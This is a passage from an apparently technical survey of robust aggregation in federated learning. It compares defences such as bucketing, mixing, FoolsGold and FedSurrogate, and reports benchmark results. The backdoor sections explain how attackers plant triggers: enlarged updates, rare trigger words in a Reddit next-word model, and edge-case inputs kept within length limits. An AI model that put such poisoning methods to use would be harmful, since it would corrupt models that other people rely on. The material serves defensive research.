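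With 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, pairing gives 13 groups, counting the client left over. On average, 4.6 of these groups contain a malicious client, so the malicious share rises from 20 percent of clients to 35 percent of groups. Groups of three would give only nine groups, and a majority would be contaminated if the five malicious clients all landed in different groups.

Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set s to the largest malicious share that the rule tolerates, divided by the actual share and rounded down. The groups are large when few clients are malicious, so the result approaches the plain mean, but when many are malicious, s is 1 and bucketing has no effect. They prove that with this choice of s, Krum and the geometric median have a squared error of the best possible order, δρ². The proof for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of clients to be malicious.

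The table gives accuracy on MNIST in the two tests described above, with and without groups of two.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

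Pairing helped every robust rule under the mimic attack, but none of them beat the mean, partly because the attack uses only benign vectors.

Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which client Krum selected when a few of 20 clients trained on wrong labels. Without bucketing, Krum selected a malicious client almost every time. The malicious clients had access to the whole dataset, while each benign client held a narrow slice of it, so the malicious updates probably resembled one another more than the benign ones did. With larger buckets, Krum's choices were spread more evenly over the clients.

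### Averaging with nearest neighbours

Allouah and colleagues' nearest neighbour mixing, whose guarantee an earlier section described, averages each update with its nearest neighbours instead of with a random group.

With 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, each average covers 13 updates. Any two sets of 13 out of 17 share at least nine, which brings the averages closer together. A malicious update far from the benign ones is left out of the benign clients' averages, because the 13 benign updates are nearer to one another. A malicious update among the benign ones may enter many of the averages, but with a weight of only one thirteenth in each. The procedure is deterministic, whereas random grouping may fail to reduce the spread in an unlucky round.

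Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with these 17 clients and a very uneven division of digits (α = 0.1). They ran five attacks: the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, the short reversed vectors of Xie and colleagues, sign-flipped updates, wrong labels and mimicry. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that harmed it most. Plain averaging without malicious clients reached 98 percent.

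| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

The median and the trimmed mean give the same result with bucketing because the seventeen clients form nine groups, and trimming four values from each end leaves only the middle one, which is the median.

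Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but it did not always help. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, the geometric median reached 92 percent accuracy alone, 81 percent with mixing and 40 percent with bucketing. Each figure is the highest accuracy at any point in the run, so the final models may have been worse.

On CIFAR-10, with only 2 of 17 clients malicious and data split fairly evenly among clients (α = 10), Baruch and colleagues' attack kept the accuracy of the median with bucketing at 10 percent, no better than guessing. Mixing was much more accurate in the same setting, and its accuracy rose further as heterogeneity fell.

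### Copies of a central update

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, kept the trimmed mean and the median but had the server add its own updates. In their method, FoundationFL, the server forms two extreme vectors from the highest and lowest values that any client sent for each parameter. It measures each update's distance to the nearer extreme vector and selects the update with the largest distance. It then adds n/2 copies of that update to the n real ones and applies the trimmed mean or the median to them all.

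In their MNIST test, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. Under an attack fitted to the trimmed mean, that rule had an error of 27 percent. Adding the copies lowered it to 5 percent, the same as without an attack. On the Purchase dataset, the copies lowered error under the same attack from 47 to 21 percent. The choice of update to copy matters. When the server instead added random vectors with the mean and standard deviation of the clients' updates, error on MNIST rose to 91 percent.

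The copies give one client great influence. With 100 clients, 51 of the 150 values for each parameter are identical, and the median equals the chosen client's value whenever at least 25 of the other 99 values lie on each side of it. FoundationFL therefore comes close to selecting a single client, as Krum does. When clients hold very different data, no single client represents the rest. The convergence proof doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the server generates the extra updates from clean data with the same distribution as the clients' combined data.

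FoundationFL performed poorly in a retest with stronger heterogeneity. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) compared it with bucketing, mixing and the paper's own method on MNIST with α = 0.3. Accuracies are averaged over four robust rules, five attacks and the whole training run.

| Method added to the robust rule | 2 malicious | 4 malicious | 6 malicious | 8 malicious |
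|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 | 17.3 |
| Bucketing | 93.3 | 89.6 | 58.8 | 17.3 |
| FoundationFL | 61.6 | 50.4 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixing | 93.9 | 91.5 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Reweighted examples | 93.6 | 93.0 | 88.9 | 54.5 |
| Reweighted examples and mixing | 93.7 | 93.4 | 90.0 | 64.6 |

Adding FoundationFL gave worse results than adding nothing, except when there were eight malicious clients. Erbani and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that extreme values come from malicious clients, which fails when benign clients differ widely and the attacker's updates stay within their range. Bucketing made no difference with six or eight malicious clients, presumably because the group size had fallen to one.

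### Reweighting each client's examples

Erbani and colleagues' own method changes how benign clients train. Each client multiplies the loss on an example with label y by

(share of y in a common target distribution) / (share of y in the client's own data)

A client whose data is 60 percent cats and 10 percent frogs, with a target of one third each, would weight its cats by 0.56 and its frogs by 3.3. With enough examples of every label, benign clients then send nearly the same gradient, which makes malicious updates easier to distinguish.

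The method deals only with differences in label proportions. It cannot help if one hospital's scans look different from another's, or if a client has no examples of a label. A client with very few frog images would give each one a large weight, which would make the client's gradient noisy. This noise may explain why adding reweighting to mixing lowered the result from 69.6 to 64.0 percent on Purchase, which has 100 classes, when two clients were malicious.

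The server also needs a target distribution, which it can compute from the label counts that clients report. Malicious clients can lie about their counts, but Erbani and colleagues report that such lies have limited influence and that the method keeps a significant advantage over earlier ones.

### Recent rules for heterogeneous data

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, start from a weakness of centred clipping. However far away a malicious update is, clipping leaves it a pull of length τ. If several malicious updates pull the same way, the result is off-centre even when the server starts from the true benign mean. Their rule ignores distant updates altogether. It repeats the step

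new v = v + (1/n) · sum of (xᵢ − v) over the updates within distance τ of v

and estimates a suitable τ from the median of the updates and their typical deviation from it.

The simulations used MNIST with 20 clients. Half of the data was sorted by digit and the rest was divided at random. With five, six and seven malicious clients, the new rule's lowest accuracy across six attacks was 95.0, 93.4 and 91.5 percent. For the best competing rule without mixing or bucketing, the lowest accuracy was 88.1, 86.8 and 65.0 percent. When 70 percent of the data was sorted and six clients were malicious, the new rule's lowest accuracy was 92.1 percent, and every competitor fell to about 10 percent under at least one attack.

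Further tests used very long malicious vectors. With six malicious clients, these were seven times as long as the benign mean. Robust rules combined with bucketing failed when more than 4 of the 20 clients were malicious. Mixing helped at moderate heterogeneity, but with six malicious clients it failed when more than 80 percent of the data was sorted. At that level of sorting, benign updates are so far apart that the nearest n − f updates often include malicious ones.

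The new rule gains most where separability holds. It clearly leads against conspicuous attacks, but with six malicious clients it scored 93.4 percent under Baruch and colleagues' attack, while a rule equivalent to centred clipping scored 95.1 percent. Under mimicry, the new rule scored 95.0 percent and the other rule 96.3 percent. The new rule's proved guarantee is also no better than that of older rules. With 4 malicious clients among 20, Wang and colleagues prove a κ of 4, compared with 2.67 for the trimmed mean.

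Ignoring distant updates also excludes those from benign clients with rare data. In the earlier example, where eight clients report 0 and two honest ones report c, the median is 0 and so is the typical deviation from it. The estimated τ shrinks to zero as v approaches 0, and the rule returns 0 with no contribution from the two clients that report c.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a weight that the server adjusts during training. The weights add up to 1, each has an upper limit, and only a fixed number of clients may have a weight above zero. In each round the server computes a trial model, the clients report their loss and gradient on it, and the server shifts weight towards clients with a low loss and a gradient that agrees with the other clients' gradients. This takes two exchanges per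 round.

Parsa and colleagues report better accuracy than existing methods, particularly with very heterogeneous data and many malicious clients. In one MNIST run, benign clients' weights soon stabilised, while malicious clients' weights stayed near zero. However, a benign client with rare data may have a high loss and a gradient that differs from the majority's, and the adjustment would reduce its weight for both reasons. A malicious client can also report any loss value, a possibility the threat model includes.

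### When the plain mean does better

Some attackers cannot send the very long vectors that ruin the plain mean. In label poisoning, the attacker corrupts the labels in a client's data. The client still runs the normal training software, so its update has a fairly normal length.

Suppose no poisoned update lies farther than A from the benign mean. With equal weights, the plain mean is then off by at most δA, which is 0.2A with 4 malicious clients among 20. As shown earlier, no (f, κ)-robust rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 spreads in this case, and the trimmed mean's proved bound is 1.63 spreads. The plain mean therefore has a better guarantee than any (f, κ)-robust rule if A is less than 2.9 spreads, and a better one than the trimmed mean if A is less than 8.2 spreads.

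If all clients hold similar data, their updates have a small spread and a poisoned update may lie many spreads from the centre, which favours a robust rule. When their data differs widely, wrong labels may move an update only slightly farther from the centre than heterogeneity does. Peng, Li and Ling (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the mean is more robust than leading robust rules in this case and that its error is of the best possible order. This is compatible with the lower bound of δζ²/4, because that bound is for malicious clients that can send anything.

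Experiments only partly support this. In one test in the FoundationFL study by Fang and colleagues, a fifth of the clients had wrong labels. The table shows error rates in percent before and after the labels were flipped. HAR contains smartphone sensor recordings of 30 users' movements, with one client per user.

| Dataset | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 → 7 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 9 |
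| Fashion-MNIST | 18 → 21 | 21 → 29 | 23 → 27 |
| HAR | 5 → 12 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 8 |
| Purchase | 17 → 32 | 21 → 28 | 23 → 32 |

The mean was the best of the three only on Fashion-MNIST. On HAR, where the differences between clients come from real users, the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while the mean's error more than doubled. These datasets may not be heterogeneous enough for the theorem to apply. In Allouah and colleagues' MNIST test, where the data were much more uneven, wrong labels reduced Krum to 13 percent accuracy, the median to 33 and the trimmed mean to 37. The geometric median, also a robust rule, still reached 94 percent.

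A malicious client that controls its own software can also choose whether to shift its update slightly or send a very large vector. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tested both attacks, along with sign-flipped updates, on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients out of ten and heterogeneous data (α = 0.3). The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Small shift | Sign-flipped update | Large random noise |
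|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| Median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
| Geometric median | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| FedTether | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 |

The median, Multi-Krum and the geometric median beat the mean by more than 60 points under large noise, but all three lost to it under the small shift. So none of them is better than the mean in general, and a server cannot know in advance which attack it will face. The trimmed mean probably collapsed under noise because the server deleted fewer than three values at each end. Deleting three would have removed every noisy value.

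The best aggregation rule can also depend on the dataset. Under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's distance-limited attack, the FoundationFL study found errors on Purchase of 34 percent with the mean, 40 percent with the trimmed mean and 49 percent with the median. On MNIST, the same attack led to an error of 90 percent with the mean and 19 percent with each of the other two.

FedTether is designed to combine the strengths of both approaches. The server measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and reduces the update's weight only if this distance is far above the typical one. If no update is that far away, the result is exactly the ordinary weighted average, so benign clients with moderately unusual data keep their full influence. In a larger test, with 50 clients and a small malicious shift, FedTether reached 60.1 percent, compared with 61.2 for the mean, 51.0 for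 the trimmed mean, 44.4 for the median and 22.5 for Multi-Krum.

Al-Masri argues that an attacker who stays below the threshold can do only limited harm, which is the bounded-harm claim again. The published settings allow an update's squared distance from the median to be at least 2.5 times the typical value, which makes the distance itself about 1.6 times the typical one. If three of ten clients were malicious and all sent the same vector at that distance, they could move the average by nearly half the typical distance, in the same direction every round. Al-Masri tested a small-shift attack that did not coordinate clients or adapt to the defence, and left coordinated and adaptive attacks to future work.

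## Backdoor attacks and honest clients with rare data

The attacks in the last two sections lower a model's accuracy on most inputs. A backdoor changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses, so most of a malicious update can match an honest one. Limits on the length of updates stop many backdoors, because a single client needs a very long update to plant one quickly. They work less well against backdoors on rare inputs, where few honest clients hold examples that would correct the model. Rules that keep these backdoors out have also rejected honest clients with unusual data.

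### A small change in an ordinary update

An attacker who wants to ruin a model has to work against honest training in every round, but one who wants a backdoor can train on correctly labelled data along with some altered examples. The resulting update improves accuracy on ordinary examples much as an honest one does, so a server that tests it on such examples will find nothing wrong.

The guarantees for robust rules offer little protection against backdoors. They limit either the output's distance from the honest mean or the loss on honest clients' data, but a small shift can still change how the model handles a few inputs, as it did in Baruch and colleagues' backdoor attack. Backdoors are therefore a problem for the claim that harm is bounded as well as for the separability assumption.

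However, in a round with m equally weighted clients, averaging reduces one client's backdoor to 1/m of its strength, and later honest training may erase it. To install the backdoor in a single round, the client has to make its update many times larger.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) measured how an enlarged update affects plain averaging. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and a next-word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. The image backdoors made the model label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds, and the text backdoors made it complete a particular sentence with a chosen word. One malicious client, selected in one round, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 percent without affecting ordinary accuracy. The rate then fell gradually as honest clients continued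 training. On CIFAR-10, attackers who controlled 1 percent of clients and enlarged their updates did as well as attackers who controlled 20 percent and only altered their data.

### Limits on length

The obvious defence is to shorten every update longer than M to length M. As with centred clipping, one malicious client among m can then move the average by at most M/m.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a limit on the length of updates using digits written by 3,383 people, each acting as a client, with 30 clients per round. The attackers, who knew the limit and kept within it, tried to make the model read sevens written by certain people as ones. In most rounds, at least 90 percent of honest updates had a length below 2. With one malicious client in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.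 A limit of 5 did not stop it, but combining that limit with a little random noise weakened the backdoor further. Even with no defence, the attack worked much less well when fewer than 1 percent of clients were malicious.

This defence doesn't depend on recognising malicious updates. A length limit of 3 leaves most honest updates unchanged and lets one malicious client move the average of 30 updates by at most 0.1. Sun and colleagues concluded that length limits considerably restrict the backdoor attacks known at the time, but expected that better attacks might exist within the same limit.

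Bagdasaryan and colleagues got less encouraging results on text. They combined a limit on update length with noise in rounds of 1,000 clients. At a limit of 15, five of their ten backdoors needed longer updates than the server allowed, but some of the others still worked when the attackers controlled 5 percent of the clients in the round. Limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

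The type of data may explain much of this disagreement. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested length limits on images and text. A limit of 10 cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90 to 26 percent without reducing ordinary accuracy, but three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time.

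In the Reddit model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, 94 percent of the parameters represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data. If a trigger sentence contains rare words, few honest updates change the parameters that hold the backdoor. Rare words also make the malicious update shorter, so a limit on update length constrains it less. Teaching the model to follow "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes", which is about 800 times rarer in the data, halved the length to 26.7.

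### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, studied this weakness using "edge-case" backdoors, which target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in the training or test data. One backdoor made a CIFAR-10 model classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another made a digit model classify sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. A third made a model classify positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

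They tested five defences: a limit on the length of updates, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a small amount of added noise. One malicious client took part in every tenth round. When the attacker controlled the client's software and could keep its update short, the backdoor got past all five defences.

An attacker who could only change the training data did less well. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the plane backdoor because training on the altered data made the update unusually long. The length limit and the geometric median only slowed the attack. On the tweets, Krum again stopped the attack but Multi-Krum did not.

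Krum can thus be either the strictest or the most harmful of these defences. It selects a single update instead of averaging, so a malicious update that it selects enters the model at full strength. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found the same in a test with 1,000 clients in one round. The honest updates were widely scattered, so Krum was very likely to select an update from a tiny group of malicious clients whose updates lay close together near the current model. Both papers concluded that Krum can make a backdoor attack more effective.

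Honest clients with the same kind of rare data are a natural defence against a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, the backdoor succeeded less often on all five tasks. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples, and weaker when they held 90 percent. A server that filters out such clients loses the updates that would weaken the backdoor.

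Inspecting the finished model isn't a general solution either. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever gives a wrong answer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This worst-case result does not rule out finding particular backdoors.

### Honest clients rejected with the attackers

Wang and colleagues also measured how often Krum and Multi-Krum selected updates from honest clients with rare data. They divided the Southwest images among the attacker and ten honest clients in a federation of 200. If Krum had chosen evenly, about 5 percent of the updates it selected would have come from these ten clients, but it never selected any of them. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round and so had neighbours with similar updates.

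In another test, 90 clients held random samples of CIFAR-10. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, an airline absent from CIFAR-10. Krum kept the attacker's backdoor out, but it also rejected this client, and the final model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor. Krum uses only one of the 90 updates per round, so it rejects nearly every client. This does little harm to most clients, because the chosen client's data resembles theirs, but no other client's data could replace the WOW images.

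Defenses conflict with fairness because the same unusual updates could come from attackers or from honest clients with rare data, an ambiguity that also underlies the lower bounds. A rule that limits how much a small, unusual group can change the model also limits how much the model can learn from a minority. Accepting unusual updates more readily exposes the minority to a different risk, because a backdoor on rare inputs mostly affects people whose data is rare. Wang and colleagues mention uncommon handwriting styles and images of particular ethnic groups as examples of such inputs.

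Researchers who develop robust rules recognise this problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an analysis of how client selection and local training affect robust averaging, describes a "fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness". *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods may exclude benign clients with rare data, which particularly affects minority groups.

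Rare classes can suffer even if no client is unusual. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a collapse in fairness under the coordinate-wise median on a dataset of network traffic, although all clients drew their data from the same distribution. According to the paper, heterogeneous data would probably make the problem worse. The paper covers one rule and one dataset, and it notes that researchers still need measures that separate the effect of a defence from that of having few examples.

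### Malicious clients that look too alike

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) reversed the usual premise in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that honest clients send different updates because each has its own data, while malicious clients with a common goal send suspiciously similar ones. It targets sybils, multiple fake clients run by one attacker.

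FoolsGold compares the directions of the clients' updates, either in one round or summed over past rounds. Before some adjustments, each client's weight is

weight(i) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between client i and any other client)

so two clients that point the same way both lose influence. One of the adjustments reduces the penalty for a client that resembles a sybil less than the sybils resemble one another. The server does not need to estimate how many clients are malicious.

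In one MNIST experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit. Under plain averaging, two sybils with mislabelled data made the model classify 96 percent of ones as sevens. FoolsGold prevented this attack even with 990 sybils. No rule can guarantee such a result when a majority of clients can send arbitrary updates. FoolsGold succeeded here because the sybils behaved as it assumes, and adding more of them made the pattern easier to detect.

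Multi-Krum did poorly in the same setting because it removed honest clients, whose updates varied more than the sybils' did. FLAME, the clustering filter described earlier, likewise treats a large, tight group as benign, while FoolsGold treats such a group as suspect. The tight group is probably honest if clients hold similar data, but probably malicious if their data differs widely and the attackers collude.

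FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker because it relies on attackers' updates resembling each other. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum, and the combination withstood a single attacker and five sybils at once. Sybils can also make their updates less alike. This weakens the attack, but it could still succeed with enough sybils. In one test, keeping the similarity below 0.01 took at least ten sybils for each honest client they had to outweigh.

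FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients that resemble other clients. On a network intrusion dataset, it mistook an honest client for one working with the attacker. Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit (2021), in *ARFED*, object that FoolsGold covers "only a very specific case", in which trusted clients all differ and malicious ones are alike. In that case, *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found it much more resistant to sybils than plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

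### Recent tests on heterogeneous data

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight backdoor defences flag malicious and honest clients. The experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with moderately heterogeneous data (α = 0.5) and a small coloured square as the trigger. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over three attacks. Snowball combines clustering with a learned anomaly detector, and AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates.

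| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90 | 82 | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 86 | 26 | 73 | 38 |
| AlignIns | 88 | 61 | 33 | 41 |
| Snowball | 55 | 5 | 100 | 88 |
| FLAME | 83 | 2 | 100 | 32 |
| FedSurrogate | 88 | 2 | 99 | 8 |

FLAME and FedSurrogate both stopped the backdoors, but FLAME also rejected about a third of the honest clients, which lowered accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 13 on CIFAR-100. Its rejection rate stayed between 31 and 32 percent on all four datasets and under all three attacks, so it probably reflects how the filter works more than how unusual the clients' data was. A filter that keeps 11 of the 20 clients, a bare majority, and removes all four malicious ones has to reject five of the 16 honest clients, or 31 percent. Snowball rejected 88 percent of the honest clients,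 keeping only about two. Abacha and colleagues ran it without its warm-up stage to fit a training run of 100 rounds, which may have worsened its results.

FedSurrogate clusters clients using only the network layers where their updates differ most in direction. It then uses scores from past rounds to readmit clients that the clustering wrongly flagged. If a client is still under suspicion, the server replaces its suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and includes the result at reduced weight. In all tests, FedSurrogate flagged between 1 and 9 percent of honest clients and kept backdoor success below 2.1 percent. This is good evidence that malicious updates can be separable in part of a network even when whole updates are hard to tell apart.

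Heterogeneity sometimes helped the defences. Against AlignIns, the backdoor succeeded 95 percent of the time on Fashion-MNIST but only 0.2 percent of the time on CIFAR-100. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates pointed in more varied directions on CIFAR-100, which made the tight group of malicious updates easier to isolate. FoolsGold showed the same contrast, with backdoor success rates of 97 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 4 percent on CIFAR-100.

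These tests were easier for the defences than those of Wang and colleagues in one important respect. No honest client had images with the coloured square, so none had data that would lead it to send an update like the attackers'. The malicious clients also trained for five passes over their data and the honest ones for two, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. The rejection rates cover all honest clients and don't show whether those with the rarest data were rejected more often. Scores from past rounds can keep a defence from rejecting a client over one unusual update, but they may not protect clients with rare data, whose updates could be unusual in every round.

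*FedBAP* (2025) also reports that most of the defences it compared became much worse on CIFAR-10 as the data grew more heterogeneous, while its own kept backdoor success low with only a minor loss of accuracy. *Buffer is All You Need* (2025) points out that earlier defences covered only some kinds of heterogeneity, and tests differences in label proportions, amount of data and features.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious or Benign?*, address the rejection of honest outliers. They combine the direction of each update with its Shapley value, an estimate of how much the client adds to the model's performance when it joins different groups of other clients. The server then corrects malicious updates instead of discarding them. They report that this works better than existing robust rules under several attacks. For a client with rare data, the outcome depends on which examples the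 server uses to measure performance. If these include no WOW planes, a client that teaches the model to recognise them appears to add nothing.

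## Measurements of the overlap between benign and malicious updates

The accuracy of a trained model shows whether a defence worked, but not whether malicious updates were separate from benign ones. A few studies measured the updates themselves. In an early test, gradient noise was far above the limit required by Krum's theorem. In several realistic federated tasks, benign updates were almost at right angles to one another, so they formed no tight cluster that a defence could look for. Other comparisons of the updates, such as checking them against trusted data, expose some attacks but not all.

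### Noise compared with Krum's limit

Krum's theorem requires the noise in a benign gradient to be small relative to the true gradient. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) measured the ratio of noise to true gradient over the first 100 training steps at several batch sizes, with all clients drawing from the same distribution. For 18 clients, 5 of them malicious, they gave Multi-Krum's limit as 0.08, which agrees with the theorem for Krum (η = 12.0, a limit of 1/12). The measured ratio exceeded the limit even at their largest batch size, 256. They concluded that Multi-Krum, though widely used, does not seem to offer any practical guarantee.

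They made the same comparison for minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the set of n − f updates with the smallest maximum pairwise distance. Its limit is much looser, on the order of (n − f)/(2f), or 1.3 for these values of n and f. With one malicious client, MDA met its condition at batch sizes of 32 and 128. With five, it failed even at 256, so the noise in a benign gradient must have been at least about as large as the true gradient.

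Gradient noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. If the noise has the same norm as the true gradient at a batch size of 256, reaching Krum's limit requires a batch 144 times as large, or about 37,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images per client at each step. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 could achieve a similar reduction, but only if the true gradient changes little over the rounds being averaged, which is unlikely at the start of training.

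The measurement covers a favourable period, because the true gradient is usually large at first and shrinks later. El Mhamdi and colleagues reported averages and standard deviations over the 100 steps, not the share of steps in which the condition held. They also cautioned that their model and dataset were academic. Their attack results are consistent with the measurement. When 8 of 20 clients sent the small shifts proposed by Baruch and colleagues, accuracy with MDA fell from 67 to about 40 percent, and larger batches made training more robust.

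Later work gives less direct evidence. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under the same attack and raised the batch size from 64 to 2,500. At 2,500, each client used all its images in every step, so benign updates differed only because of which images each client happened to hold. Most rules did better with larger batches, but only one, a clustering rule described below, reached an acceptable accuracy.

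In *FL-OA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the average squared distance of benign updates from their mean on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This spread rose early in training and then fell. Surprisingly, its peak was lower when the data was more heterogeneous. They explain that a client with few classes mainly changes the parameters for those classes, so its update involves fewer parameters. But if clients change different parameters, their mean update is also shorter. The guarantees depend on the ratio between the spread and the length of the mean, so a smaller spread does not make such updates easier to defend.

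### Benign updates at right angles

Angles give an estimate of that ratio. The cosine similarity of two updates x and y is

cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) measured the cosine between clients' updates, without any attackers, to find out why training gains so little from larger groups of clients. In three of their four tasks, the data was naturally divided among clients: handwritten characters by writer, lines from Shakespeare's plays by role, and posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow by author. The fourth task used CIFAR-100, divided artificially among 500 clients. In each round, 50 clients made one pass over their own data, and Charles and colleagues averaged the cosine over all pairs of clients.

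On all four tasks, the average cosine dropped close to zero within a few rounds. Consistent with this, the length of the averaged update on Stack Overflow fell as one over the square root of the number of clients, as it does for vectors at right angles. When each client instead sent a single gradient computed on all its data, the cosines were much larger, especially in the middle of training. The extra steps of local training therefore seem to make the clients' updates less alike.

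If benign updates have equal length L and average cosine c, the mean of m of them has squared length

L² · (1 + (m − 1)c) / m

and their squared spread is L² minus this amount. When c is zero, the spread is √(m − 1) times as long as the mean, which is 7 times for 50 clients. The table applies the same formula to the earlier example of 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. It gives the average cosine that the 16 benign updates need before a rule's proved coefficient κ ensures that its output does not point backwards.

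| Rule | κ | Average cosine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 7.77 | 0.88 |
| Median, geometric median | 7.11 | 0.87 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.43 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| Rule proposed by Gaucher and colleagues | 1 | 0.47 |
| Smallest κ possible for any rule | 1/3 | 0.20 |

When the cosines are near zero, even a perfect rule of this kind is not guaranteed to move the model in the right direction in a given round. Training may still succeed, because these are worst-case bounds, but the theory no longer explains why it does.

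Charles and colleagues also found that benign updates can be extremely long. They trained on the handwritten characters with different numbers of clients per round and counted the runs in which accuracy at least halved in a single round. No run failed in this way with 10 clients per round, but 80 percent did with 800. Each failure came with a spike in the length of the averaged update. Larger groups were more likely to include a client whose data the current model fitted badly, which produced a huge gradient. Limiting the length of updates stopped the failures, so a defence designed to stop attackers can be useful even when every client is honest.

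### Small cosines in high dimensions

Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. The cosine of two random vectors with d coordinates averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.00045 for a model with five million parameters. Even a cosine of 0.01 would be 22 standard deviations from zero and strong evidence that two updates have something in common.

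Suppose each benign update consists of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 10. In a space with this many dimensions, the individual parts are at right angles to one another, so the cosine between two updates is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. The cosine between a single update and the shared direction is 0.10. Averaging 50 updates leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the individual part to 1.4, which raises that cosine to 0.58. Averaging can therefore recover a direction that is barely detectable in any one update, while a rule that selects a single client's update, such as Krum, leaves the cosine at 0.10.

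If many benign updates have length L and are at right angles to one another, any two are √2 · L apart, but each is only about L from the mean of them all. A malicious update close to the mean is therefore closer to every benign update than they are to one another, so a rule that selects the most central update will select the malicious one. A filter that selects a tight cluster may also select malicious updates, because malicious clients that send identical vectors may form the only cluster.

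One result from Li and colleagues shows this effect. On MNIST with very uneven data, Krum reached 78.6 percent accuracy without an attack and 93.8 percent when 5 of the 20 clients used the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues. The geometric median's accuracy rose from 57.6 to 93.7 percent under the same attack. Accuracy probably rose because the malicious updates were close to the benign mean, which is also the reason given earlier for Krum's gain on Purchase.

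Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to high dimension itself. Their plot shows that the gap between the largest and smallest pairwise distances, relative to the smallest, shrinks as dimensions are added. This shrinkage makes distances less informative only if malicious updates become harder to tell apart at the same rate. For independent noise, the random variation in distances shrinks too, so even slightly more noise in a malicious update would stand out. A more serious difficulty is that attackers can match the distances between benign updates.

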